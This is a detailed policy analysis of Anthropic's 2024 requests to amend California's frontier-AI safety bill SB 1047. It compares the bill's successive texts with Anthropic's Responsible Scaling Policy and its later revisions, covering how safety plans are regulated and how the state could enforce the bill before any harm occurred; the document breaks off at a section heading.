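# Anthropic's Requests to Amend California's SB 1047 in 2024

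## The bill, Anthropic's own policy and the sequence of events

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, both houses of the Legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required companies that train such models to write and follow a safety plan and be accountable to the state for it. No American law of that kind existed at the time.

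Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, was one of the few companies the bill was likely to cover. In July 2024 it told the Legislature that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made the changes it listed (the July letter). About a month later, after lawmakers had made some of those changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Governor Newsom a more favorable assessment (the August letter). To understand Anthropic's requests, a reader needs to know the version of the bill it was responding to in July and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary safety plan it was already following.

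### The bill in July 2024

Lawmakers amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. The July text is the eighth amended version, dated July 3 (LegiScan, 2024).

The July text applied to "covered models". Until the end of 2026, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would set the two computing thresholds by regulation, while the $100 million floor would change only with inflation. Many of the bill's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which were copies of a covered model and lighter modifications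 of it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis of the June version, described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
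- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model supplied precise instructions for the attack;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

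The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that anyone could get from sources other than a covered model. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what the other software could do.

A developer's duties began before training. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut the model down promptly. It also had to adopt a written "safety and security protocol", the plan at the center of the later dispute. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill specified only that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. The protocol also had to identify which tests and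 test results would provide this assurance, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the testing. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division.

A second group of duties applied before a developer used or released the model. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, ensure that people could trace the model's actions to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use the model commercially or publicly, or provide it to others for such use. After release, the developer had to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, undergo a yearly audit by an outside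 firm.

Only two state officials could sue under the bill. The Attorney General could enforce any part of it, and the Labor Commissioner could enforce the whistleblower section where a breach also violated the Labor Code. A worker harmed by a breach of that section could ask a court for temporary relief. The bill gave victims of a catastrophe no new right to sue but left their rights under other laws intact. The state could seek a civil penalty even for a breach that caused no harm.

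Some of the July text had little to do with the safety of a developer's own models. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect identifying information from customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators and developers would both have had to publish uniform price schedules. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

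The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. The Privacy Committee's analysts firmly supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. But they considered the text unfinished. Wiener had promised the committee further work on enforcement and whistleblower protections, so both subjects were already open to change before Anthropic wrote its letter.

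### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The RSP is one procedure the analysts could have meant. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on September 19, 2023, and stayed in force until the company issued its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) on October 15, 2024, so it applied throughout the debate on SB 1047.

The policy dealt with catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic meant, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. Measured in dollars, this is a far higher bar than the bill's $500 million. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely patterned on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens:

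| Level | What a model at this level can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that poses a catastrophic risk (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, too unreliable to be of much practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; usage rules; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of replicating itself without human help | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; release only after expert testers fail to extract seriously dangerous help |
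| ASL-4 and above | Left for later definition | Left for later definition |

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its leading model in September 2023, as ASL-2. It committed to defining ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to defining each later level before it trained models at the level below.

Anthropic used tests to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards. It committed to testing for the next level's capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were additional computing power. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a safety margin of about sixfold in effective compute. A model just below the warning threshold in one test would therefore be tested again before it used up that margin.

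If a model reached the mark, Anthropic could continue training only with the next level's security measures active. Without them, it had to pause and study the result. It then had to either design a better test, if it concluded that the first had been too cautious, or wait to resume training until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. If a model had already passed the danger threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and senior executives would consider deleting them.

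The RSP and the bill's July text both called for a written plan, tests for dangerous capabilities, a named person responsible and conditions under which work must stop. But the bill's main duties depended on the size and cost of a training run, while the RSP's heavier safeguards depended on what a model turned out to be able to do.

The other difference was that nobody outside Anthropic could compel it to follow the RSP. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the RSP as protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting". A Responsible Scaling Officer, who was an Anthropic employee, reported every quarter to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body. The board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, provided that Anthropic published the change before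 acting on it. The company also promised to publish test results where possible. Outsiders could therefore notice and criticize some kinds of backsliding, but the policy gave no regulator, auditor or court a role in enforcing it.

In its July letter to the Legislature, Anthropic (2024) drew on its experience with the RSP. It said it had applied the policy to "two major product launches" and found it effective, and a reasonable burden for any company with the means to train a covered model. Anthropic did not name the launches. Judging from the dates, they were probably the Claude 3 models of March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, the company's most prominent releases in that period. If so, Anthropic had practiced the testing and the paperwork, but it had rated both releases ASL-2 and had not yet had to release a model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

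Anthropic also acknowledged that the first launch of its RSP exposed many ambiguities, even though its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy. When it announced the RSP, the company had written that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. In the July letter, it used this experience to argue against letting the state write the contents of such plans into law.

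### What "support if amended" means

Organizations that write to the California Legislature about a bill usually state a position in the subject line. APA California's *Sample Position Letter* (2021), a template from the state's association of planners, lists the usual positions as support, support if amended, neutral if amended, oppose unless amended, and oppose. An organization that writes "support if amended" offers to support the bill in exchange for specified changes, but does not support it in its present form. One that writes "oppose unless amended" opposes the bill until it gets the changes it wants, which may be the same ones.

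The distinction matters in practice because committee staff list supporters and opponents in the analyses that legislators read before a vote. The Senate Labor and Public Employment Committee counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition but does not accept "support if amended" as a position, according to its *Letter Policy*, although its consultants read every letter. In 2020, another Senate committee also listed "oppose unless amended" as opposition and treated "support if amended" as no position, according to the California Senate's *Position Letters* page. The Senate Human Services Committee, however, leaves both kinds of conditional letter out of its analyses.

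These are Senate rules, and Anthropic wrote to an Assembly committee, whose staff may have recorded the letter differently. Still, the rules suggest that the label "support if amended" carries little formal weight. The sender of such a letter may not be listed as either supporting or opposing the bill, and the letter's influence then depends on how much lawmakers want the sender's support.

Anthropic would not support the July text of the bill, but it committed to supporting the bill if lawmakers made all of its proposed amendments. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not support the bill". Lawmakers later made only some of the amendments.

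### From the July letter to the veto

The letter went to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill before the full Assembly voted. The main events of 2024 ran as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 21 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| July 3 | The July text appears |
| July 23 | Anthropic sends the July letter |
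| August 15 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes the bill, with amendments to follow |
| August 19 | The first amended text of August appears |
| August 21 | Amodei sends the August letter to Newsom |
| August 22 | The second amended text of August appears |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate approves the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill |

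Amodei gave his judgment of the bill on August 21, when the latest version in print was that of August 19. The bill was amended again on August 22. LegiScan lists no later amendments, so both houses voted on that version (the final text), and any comparison between Anthropic's requests and the outcome has to use it.

*Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Waters, 2024) quoted Amodei's view that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Amodei added that Anthropic was not certain of this and that some parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous".

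The Senate had to vote twice because the Assembly amended the bill after the first vote. One senator opposed it in May and nine did in August, even though the August amendments had softened it. Newsom then vetoed the bill, chiefly because it singled out models by their size rather than by the risks of their use. The Legislature did not override the veto by the November 30 deadline.

Wiener later introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, provides for reporting serious safety incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers.

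## Requiring a safety plan without dictating its contents

A law on safety plans can require a company to have a plan, publish it, follow it and make it a good one. Officials can check whether a plan exists and is public without knowing much about AI, and with access to the company's records they can check whether its staff follow it. Judging whether the plan is good requires knowing which precautions work. Anthropic's objections to the July text were mostly about who should make that judgment, and when.

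| Demand | July text | July letter |
|---|---|---|
| Have a plan | Required before training began | Accepted |
| Publish it | Not required; the developer sent a copy to the Frontier Model Division | Proposed, with redactions |
| Follow it | Required; the developer had to implement the plan "as written" | Accepted |
| Make it good | Required; the plan had to provide reasonable assurance and cover a list of topics | Rejected as a direct duty; a plan's quality would count in court after a catastrophe |

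Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", meaning that frontier developers should have some kind of safety plan, be transparent and honest with the public about how it worked, and have an incentive to make it effective. Such an incentive is weaker than a duty to make the plan effective. Under Anthropic's amendments, the company alone would decide what its plan contained, but the state could act against it for failing to write, publish or implement a plan, or for making materially false statements about one.

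Anthropic was less clear about whether a company would have to follow its plan. In the letter's summary, the state would only make sure that companies published their plans and did not misrepresent whether they followed them, so a company that openly departed from its plan would break no rule. But in the detailed list of amendments, failure to implement the plan was a violation. The detailed list is probably the better guide, since it was closer to the wording of a bill.

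Anthropic asked for more public disclosure than the July text required. According to LegiScan's copy of that text, a developer had to send the Division an updated protocol within 10 business days of any change but did not have to publish any version.

### The argument from the RSP

Anthropic's case for leaving the contents to companies ran roughly as follows:

1. Months of drafting had not kept the RSP from proving ambiguous at its first launch.
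2. The RSP was the first policy of its kind and was less than a year old, so nobody had longer experience.
3. State officials had never built a frontier model and could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.
4. The law should therefore leave companies free to experiment and revise, and should not prescribe what their plans contain.

The premises about the RSP itself are well supported, partly by Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which the company published two months before the letter. Anthropic acknowledged there that the policy was ambiguous in places, and it expected overly specific requirements to become outdated where research questions were still open. Experts disagreed about which risks to prioritize, even for biological and chemical weapons. Question-and-answer tests were quick to run but could be a poor guide to real danger. Trials that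 compared people using a model with people using a search engine were more useful but slow. Testers could not guarantee that they had found everything a model could do.

A few months after the letter, Anthropic reported on its first review of its own compliance in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late. The policy had not made clear where to record changes to its provisional tests, and standard techniques might have slightly improved the model's performance in some evaluations. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

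A three-day delay of this kind would have been a breach under both the July text and Anthropic's amendments, because both required a company to implement its plan. Anthropic's version, however, left a company free to write itself a looser schedule. That would prevent trivial violations, but it would also reward companies for promising little.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Not knowing which tests work is a reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, and the July text did not name any. Developers had to choose their own tests, state which results would be good enough, review the protocol every year and describe how they would change it. They had to "consider" guidance from the Frontier Model Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, but did not have to follow it. Anthropic was largely worried about how the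 Division and the courts would later interpret a broad standard. That worry had some basis, because the Division's guidance could include "more specific components of or requirements under" a developer's duties.

It is less clear whether one company's experience supports a rule for all. Anthropic was describing its own experience in a letter about a bill that would have regulated it, and the letter did not describe any of the ambiguities the company had found. Anthropic had also written its policy voluntarily, so its experience is weak evidence about companies that would rather not have one. But other companies probably faced the same difficulty. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had adopted similar frameworks, and 16 companies had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one. All of these efforts were recent, and California had no settled standard to copy.

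Anthropic's experience also supported part of the July text. In *Reflections*, Anthropic explained that it had tried to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, and the July text would have required every developer to do something similar. Anthropic wrote that clear commitments of this kind help keep pressure to release products from weakening standards, although the thresholds may be crude.

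### Whether a weak plan could pass

Under Anthropic's amendments, a company could have complied with a one-page plan that promised almost nothing, as long as it published the plan and followed it. Anthropic accepted this, writing in its July letter that honest skeptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". The peril was liability if a catastrophe followed, which can deter companies from adopting weak plans but cannot stop them.

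Anthropic (2024) stated the problem more directly in its August letter, writing that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak" practices and face only public disapproval. It also wanted harder incentives and suggested stronger liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, or regulation of insurance.

Publishing the safety plans would have given some protection by itself. Researchers, journalists and competitors could have compared the plans and criticized the weak ones, and Anthropic expected best practices to emerge over time. But if the science was as immature as Anthropic described, outsiders would also have had trouble telling a good plan from a bad one. They would have known less about the models than the state officials whose judgment Anthropic doubted, because the officials could have demanded documents.

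Anthropic opposed prescriptive rules at the time, but in its August letter it thought they could make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had established best practices. It cited aerospace and automobiles as mature industries where such rules often work.

### A test for scaling-policy logic

Some of Anthropic's requests grew out of the RSP, and others had little to do with it. A request belongs to the first group if Anthropic used its experience with the RSP to argue for it, or if the change would let a document like the RSP satisfy the law.

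Letting developers decide what their safety plans contain meets both conditions, while the request to delete the uniform pricing rule meets neither. Anthropic argued that the rule was unrelated to catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the AI and cloud computing markets. A developer could also have published its prices regardless of what its safety plan contained.

The test concerns only where a request came from. A request can follow from the RSP and still mainly benefit the company, and one that fails the test may be sensible.

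### The clauses on testing and publication

Anthropic listed its requests on testing and publication among its "minor changes", but they determined much of what a developer would have had to document and when.

| Subject | July text | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The protocol names specific tests and sufficient results before training | Expect less precision | The protocol describes a testing procedure before training; the developer records specific tests and results before release |
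| Replication by third parties | The protocol gives enough detail | Expect less reproducibility | The later record gives enough detail |
| Use before the risk assessment | Possibly barred, even for testing | Remove any bar on external testing | Allowed if solely for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance |
| Publication | None; a copy goes to the Division | Publish a redacted version in place of filing | Publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General |
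| Retention of the protocol | No period set | Five years | As long as the model is available for use, plus five years |

Anthropic made the request about tests because training a frontier model can take several months, and a developer cannot describe at the start, in complete and reproducible detail, every test it will run at the end. The company added that, in its experience, safety plans were still "wet clay" and that strict rules could lock the industry into poor practices. This argument comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

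Lawmakers made most of this change. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gave much the same explanation for it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that testing can be iterative and that a developer may be unable to specify the tests up front.

The change made it easier for a developer to choose tests that it expected its model to pass, because it no longer had to name the tests and passing results before training. The final text limited this danger by requiring the developer to take reasonable care to evaluate the risk in its testing procedure and to keep a record of the tests it used, which an outside auditor could inspect where the audit required it.

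Anthropic got less than it wanted on replication. Lawmakers moved the requirement from the protocol to the later record and softened it with the words "as and when reasonably possible", but they still expected enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing. This standard could be difficult to meet for some useful methods. In *Reflections*, Anthropic had described expert red-teaming, where specialists try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, as valuable but less reproducible than other tests.

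Anthropic's request about external testing addressed a drafting problem. The July text required a developer to assess a model's dangers "before using" it. Read strictly, this could have stopped a developer from giving the model to outside testers until it had already been tested, which Anthropic called a potential "catch-22". The final text exempted use exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with other laws. Anthropic did not cite the RSP in arguing for this change, but the request was consistent with it. The RSP called for expert testing before the release of a more dangerous model, and the strict reading of the July text could have made that testing unlawful if the experts came from outside the company.

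The request to publish a redacted protocol passes for a similar reason, because Anthropic already published its RSP. Anthropic wanted publication to replace filing, but the final text required both. The Attorney General could also ask for the full protocol, which would be exempt from California's public records law. Anthropic proposed allowing redactions "as appropriate", while the final text allowed them only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. A developer that materially changed its protocol had 30 days to publish the new version.

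The retention period has no clear link to the RSP. The final period was also longer than the one Anthropic proposed. A developer that offered a model for three years would have had to keep the protocol for eight.

### What a protocol still had to contain

Anthropic's larger request, that a plan's contents be "up to the company", did not make it into the final text. The July text listed ten requirements for a protocol, and the final text listed nine. Lawmakers had removed only the requirement on replication, which they moved to the testing record. The protocol still had to:

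- specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- state its requirements objectively, so that a third party could readily check compliance;
- identify a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives;
- explain how the testing dealt with later modifications of the model;
- explain how the testing dealt with the possibility that the model could help to modify or create other models;
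- describe how the developer would meet its obligations under the law;
- describe how it would put the required safeguards in place;
- set out the conditions for a full shutdown;
- set out the procedure for changing the protocol.

The amended bill still required a good plan, but it changed the standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. Calvin explained reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A one-page plan with no serious testing would have broken the law.

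In the August letter, Anthropic nonetheless described the amended bill as requiring companies to adopt a protocol "whose details are up to them". That is accurate if "details" means the choice of tests, thresholds and safeguards, but misleading if it suggests that a company could decide which subjects to cover or how careful to be. A document like the RSP, with its capability tests, conditions for pausing and amendment procedure, would have covered much of what the bill required, but Anthropic would probably have had to add material on full shutdowns and modified copies of its models.

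### How Anthropic revised its own plan

Because Newsom vetoed the bill, Anthropic remained free to change the RSP as it liked. Its later revisions to the RSP are the best available evidence on whether companies should control the contents of their plans, and they support both sides.

The policy's first major revision took effect in October 2024, 16 days after the veto. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it found could miss new risks or be too cautious, and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin because the science could not support such a precise figure.

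If California had copied the first RSP into its regulations in the summer of 2024, by autumn the state would have been enforcing rules that Anthropic, which wrote them, considered outdated. This supports the July letter's argument against prescriptive rules. However, each of these changes also loosened a constraint on Anthropic, and the company could make them without outside approval.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before developing models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from stolen weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first put ASL-3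 safeguards into effect.

Anthropic's central pledge did not change. It described the October 2024 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and it used the same words in May 2025.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic explained that the risk to society depended on what all developers did, and that if one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic now committed to delaying development only if it clearly led its competitors, or if it had strong evidence that all of them had adequate safety measures that it had not yet matched. Both commitments applied only to models powerful enough to speed up research dramatically in fields such as AI or weapons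 development. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside expert would have to review a report only if it covered one of these very powerful models and the public version left out important information.

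Some of the reasons for the new version strengthen the case for flexibility. Anthropic had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results and finished after more powerful models had appeared. Eighteen months after the August letter, Anthropic still could not specify in great detail beforehand which tests or safeguards would be needed. It also credited the RSP with pushing it to build better systems for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that a plan a company writes for itself can change what the company does.

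Anthropic dropped the pledge partly because of ambiguity, but mainly because its competitors had made no equivalent promise. Unlike a voluntary policy, a law that applies to every developer can solve that problem. Under the July letter's version of the bill, Anthropic could lawfully have dropped the pledge as long as it published the change. Under the final text, it could have rewritten its protocol, but the new one would still have had to meet the standard of reasonable care. It would also still have been banned from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, although a court might have had to decide how far competitors' conduct affected what was reasonable.

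The pledge may have been weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, noted that earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They preferred that the company admit this openly rather than make a promise it would not keep, but they worried that it would still be "grading its own homework" and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

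Anthropic's view of outside judgment also shifted. In July 2024, it asked that the state not "prescribe or enforce" the contents of a plan. In version 3.0, it wrote that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations was probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments were adequate, possibly through national regulation. It still considered fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. But a third party with the power to judge safety arguments could reject a plan before anyone was harmed, which is closer to what the bill's July text required than to Anthropic's proposed replacement.

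## State enforcement before any harm has occurred

Pre-harm enforcement means the state acts against a developer that has broken a rule, even though no one has yet been harmed. Speeding fines are similar, because they penalize drivers for creating a risk whether or not there is an accident. SB 1047 mostly regulated precautions, so its effect on a careless company depended heavily on what the state could do before a catastrophe.

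The July text gave the state several instruments:

- A civil penalty is a sum that a company pays to the state for breaking the law, without any criminal conviction.
- Injunctive relief is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An order could be as mild as publishing a document or as severe as shutting down a model.
- Deletion of a model and its weights was the most drastic court order that the July text mentioned.
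- Criminal liability for perjury threatened the executive who signed a false certification.

The Attorney General could also have sought damages and legal costs. Damages normally compensate for a loss, so they would rarely have mattered before any harm occurred. But a developer that lost a lawsuit over a harmless breach might still have had to pay the state's legal costs.

### Anthropic's objection and the three exceptions

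In the July letter, Anthropic objected that the state could sue for "large penalties" when a safety plan fell short of the bill's standards, even if no harm had occurred. A developer could write a plan in good faith and learn only in court that the state interpreted reasonable assurance differently. The threat of penalties could also push companies to adopt useless measures if the state misjudged what works. Anthropic drew on its experience with the RSP to support this objection and its request to narrow pre-harm enforcement.

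Anthropic did not ask lawmakers to abolish pre-harm enforcement. In its detailed list of amendments, it would have kept it for three situations:

- a company fails to develop, publish or implement a safety and security protocol;
- a company makes materially false statements about its protocol;
- there is an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

A court can usually settle the first two triggers from documents and testimony, without deciding what good AI safety requires. The third requires a judgment about danger, and Anthropic did not define "imminent" or explain how the state would prove such a risk. It also left this trigger out of the shorter summary in the same letter, which limited pre-harm enforcement to honesty and transparency. Anthropic probably did not intend this, but under a literal reading of the summary, the state could not have stopped a company from releasing a model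 it knew to be catastrophically dangerous, as long as the company was honest about its plan.

The three triggers would have limited enforcement of other duties as well as disputes about the quality of a plan. The July text also required developers to protect their models from theft, to be able to shut them down and to report safety incidents. Under Anthropic's list, the state could have acted on a breach of these duties before harm occurred only if the breach also violated the company's own plan or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, but failing to report one at all would not by itself have met any of the triggers. The argument about immature science does not explain this gap, because a court can determine whether a report is missing without relying on a theory of AI safety.

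Anthropic did not propose penalty amounts, object to the percentages in the July text, or specify which instruments should go with which trigger.

### How the August amendments reversed the conditions

Both versions of the bill allowed some instruments for any violation and reserved others for cases of harm or imminent risk. In August, lawmakers swapped the two groups. A comparison of LegiScan's copy of the July text with the final text gives this picture:

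| Instrument | July text | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties on developers for safety violations | For any violation from 2026 | Only for the three triggers | Only for a violation from 2026 that caused harm or posed an imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's training compute cost; 30 percent for a later violation | No amount proposed | Same percentages |
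| Court orders | Only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk | Only for the three triggers | For any violation |
| Deletion of the model | Named as a possible order, on the same condition | Replace with "full securing" | Not named |
| Certification of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Remove references to perjury | Unsworn statement |

Under the July text, the maximum penalty for a first violation would normally have exceeded $10 million, because a newly trained covered model had, by definition, used more than $100 million of computing power. Computing costs were calculated from average cloud prices at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid.

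In this part of the bill's final text, "harm" included death, bodily harm, property damage and theft, with no minimum amount. The state therefore would not have had to wait for a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, before seeking a penalty. If poor security had let a thief copy a model's weights, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation caused a theft of property, even if the thief never used the weights.

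Lawmakers also changed what had to cause the harm. The July text let a court issue an order if the *model* had caused harm or posed an imminent risk, while the final text let the state collect a penalty only if the *violation* had caused harm or posed such a risk. If a model helped someone damage property and the developer had not published its protocol, the Attorney General would have had to link the damage to the failure to publish.

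The final text allowed a penalty for a violation that was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", but it is unclear whether "imminent" also applied to "threat". If it did not, the Attorney General might have argued that skipping a test of whether a model could help with biological weapons was itself a threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for a narrower condition, that the risk be both imminent and catastrophic.

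Some penalties were still possible without harm, but only for other conduct. The state could fine an operator of a large computing cluster up to $50,000 for a first violation of the customer identification rules. It could also fine outside auditors, and a developer that violated the whistleblower section could owe a penalty under the Labor Code. In some situations, the state could therefore have fined an auditor for misreporting a developer's breach without being able to fine the developer for the breach itself.

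Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could still sue over any violation, but could win less money if the violation was harmless. Contemporary descriptions tended to simplify this change. ABC News reported in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* that the bill "limited the state attorney general's power to sue violators". De Castro e Silva, a critic quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, complained that the bill could no longer penalize developers preemptively and now addressed safety "only after damage has occurred". That was largely true of fines, although the state could still seek one for an imminent threat. It was not true of the whole bill, because a court could order a developer to act before any damage occurred.

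### A skipped test under each version

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. The developer promises in its protocol to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, but its staff skip the test to meet a release date. The model turns out to be harmless. An employee later tells the Attorney General, who sues over the violation, which occurred in 2026.

| Question | July text | Anthropic's request | Final text |
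|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer break a rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $20 million | Not specified; $20 million if the July percentages stayed | None |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $60 million | Not specified; $60 million if the July percentages stayed | None |
| Could a court order the developer to run the test? | No | Probably | Yes, if general law on injunctions allowed it |

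The developer violates every version of the bill because each required it to implement its own protocol. The July text would have exposed it to a heavy fine but not to a court order, because the model had done no harm and posed no imminent risk. The bill set maximum fines, so a court could have imposed less. It did not explain how to count violations, so two tests skipped during the same release might have counted as one violation or as a first violation and a later one.

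A developer that skipped a promised test but released a harmless model would have fared better under the final text than under Anthropic's proposal. Skipping the test is a failure to implement a protocol, which was one of Anthropic's proposed triggers for pre-harm enforcement. Under the final text, the developer's only clear financial risk was having to pay legal costs. The maximum penalty would have returned to $20 million if the Attorney General could show that releasing the model without the test had created an imminent danger, but this would have been difficult to prove because the model was harmless.

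If the developer had never promised the test, leaving it out of the plan would not have broken any rule under Anthropic's version. Under the July and final texts, a court could have considered whether the plan was adequate without the test, but only the July text would have allowed a fine if the omission had caused no harm.

### Whether existing law restrained court orders

Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, presented the change to injunctive relief as a simplification. He argued that California law already allows an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. In his view, this made the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary", and the bill did not need a separate condition.

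In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) acknowledged that lawmakers had substantially narrowed pre-harm enforcement, but objected that the Attorney General could still use court orders to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach".

The bill included a duty to take reasonable care, so the Attorney General could have asked a judge to find a company's protocol inadequate and order the company to add tests or safeguards. Anthropic had opposed something similar in July, when it objected to the state deciding what a plan should contain. Such an order could also cost a company more than a fine if it delayed the release of an important model.

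Calvin's reply is strongest for the most disruptive orders, because a judge who must find a threat of irreparable injury is unlikely to shut down a model over a late document. In some cases, this requirement would have been stricter than the July condition. If a model had once caused minor property damage but posed no further danger, the July text would have allowed a court order, while the general rule requires a continuing threat.

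The reply has two weaknesses, however. First, the final text did not mention irreparable injury, so the protection depended on how judges applied the general rule to this law. Because lawmakers had deleted an explicit condition of harm or imminent risk, judges might have inferred that the Attorney General no longer had to meet such a strict test. Second, the Legislature can set a lower standard. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, a whistleblower can obtain a suitable order by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. SB 1047's final text did not set a lower standard for the Attorney General's lawsuits, which supports Calvin's reading but does not settle the matter.

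The second weakness concerns declaratory relief, a court ruling on what the law requires that does not itself order anyone to act. The final text allowed this too, and Calvin did not discuss it. An Attorney General could have asked a court to declare that a protocol fell below the standard of reasonable care. The developer would have paid no penalty, but ignoring the ruling would have been reckless.

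Anthropic seems to have regarded the problem as manageable. It thought the remaining burdens would probably be tolerable if the executive branch used its powers judiciously, and it urged the state to focus on catastrophic risk. It therefore worried mostly about how a future Attorney General might use a broad power.

### Unpublished protocols and false statements

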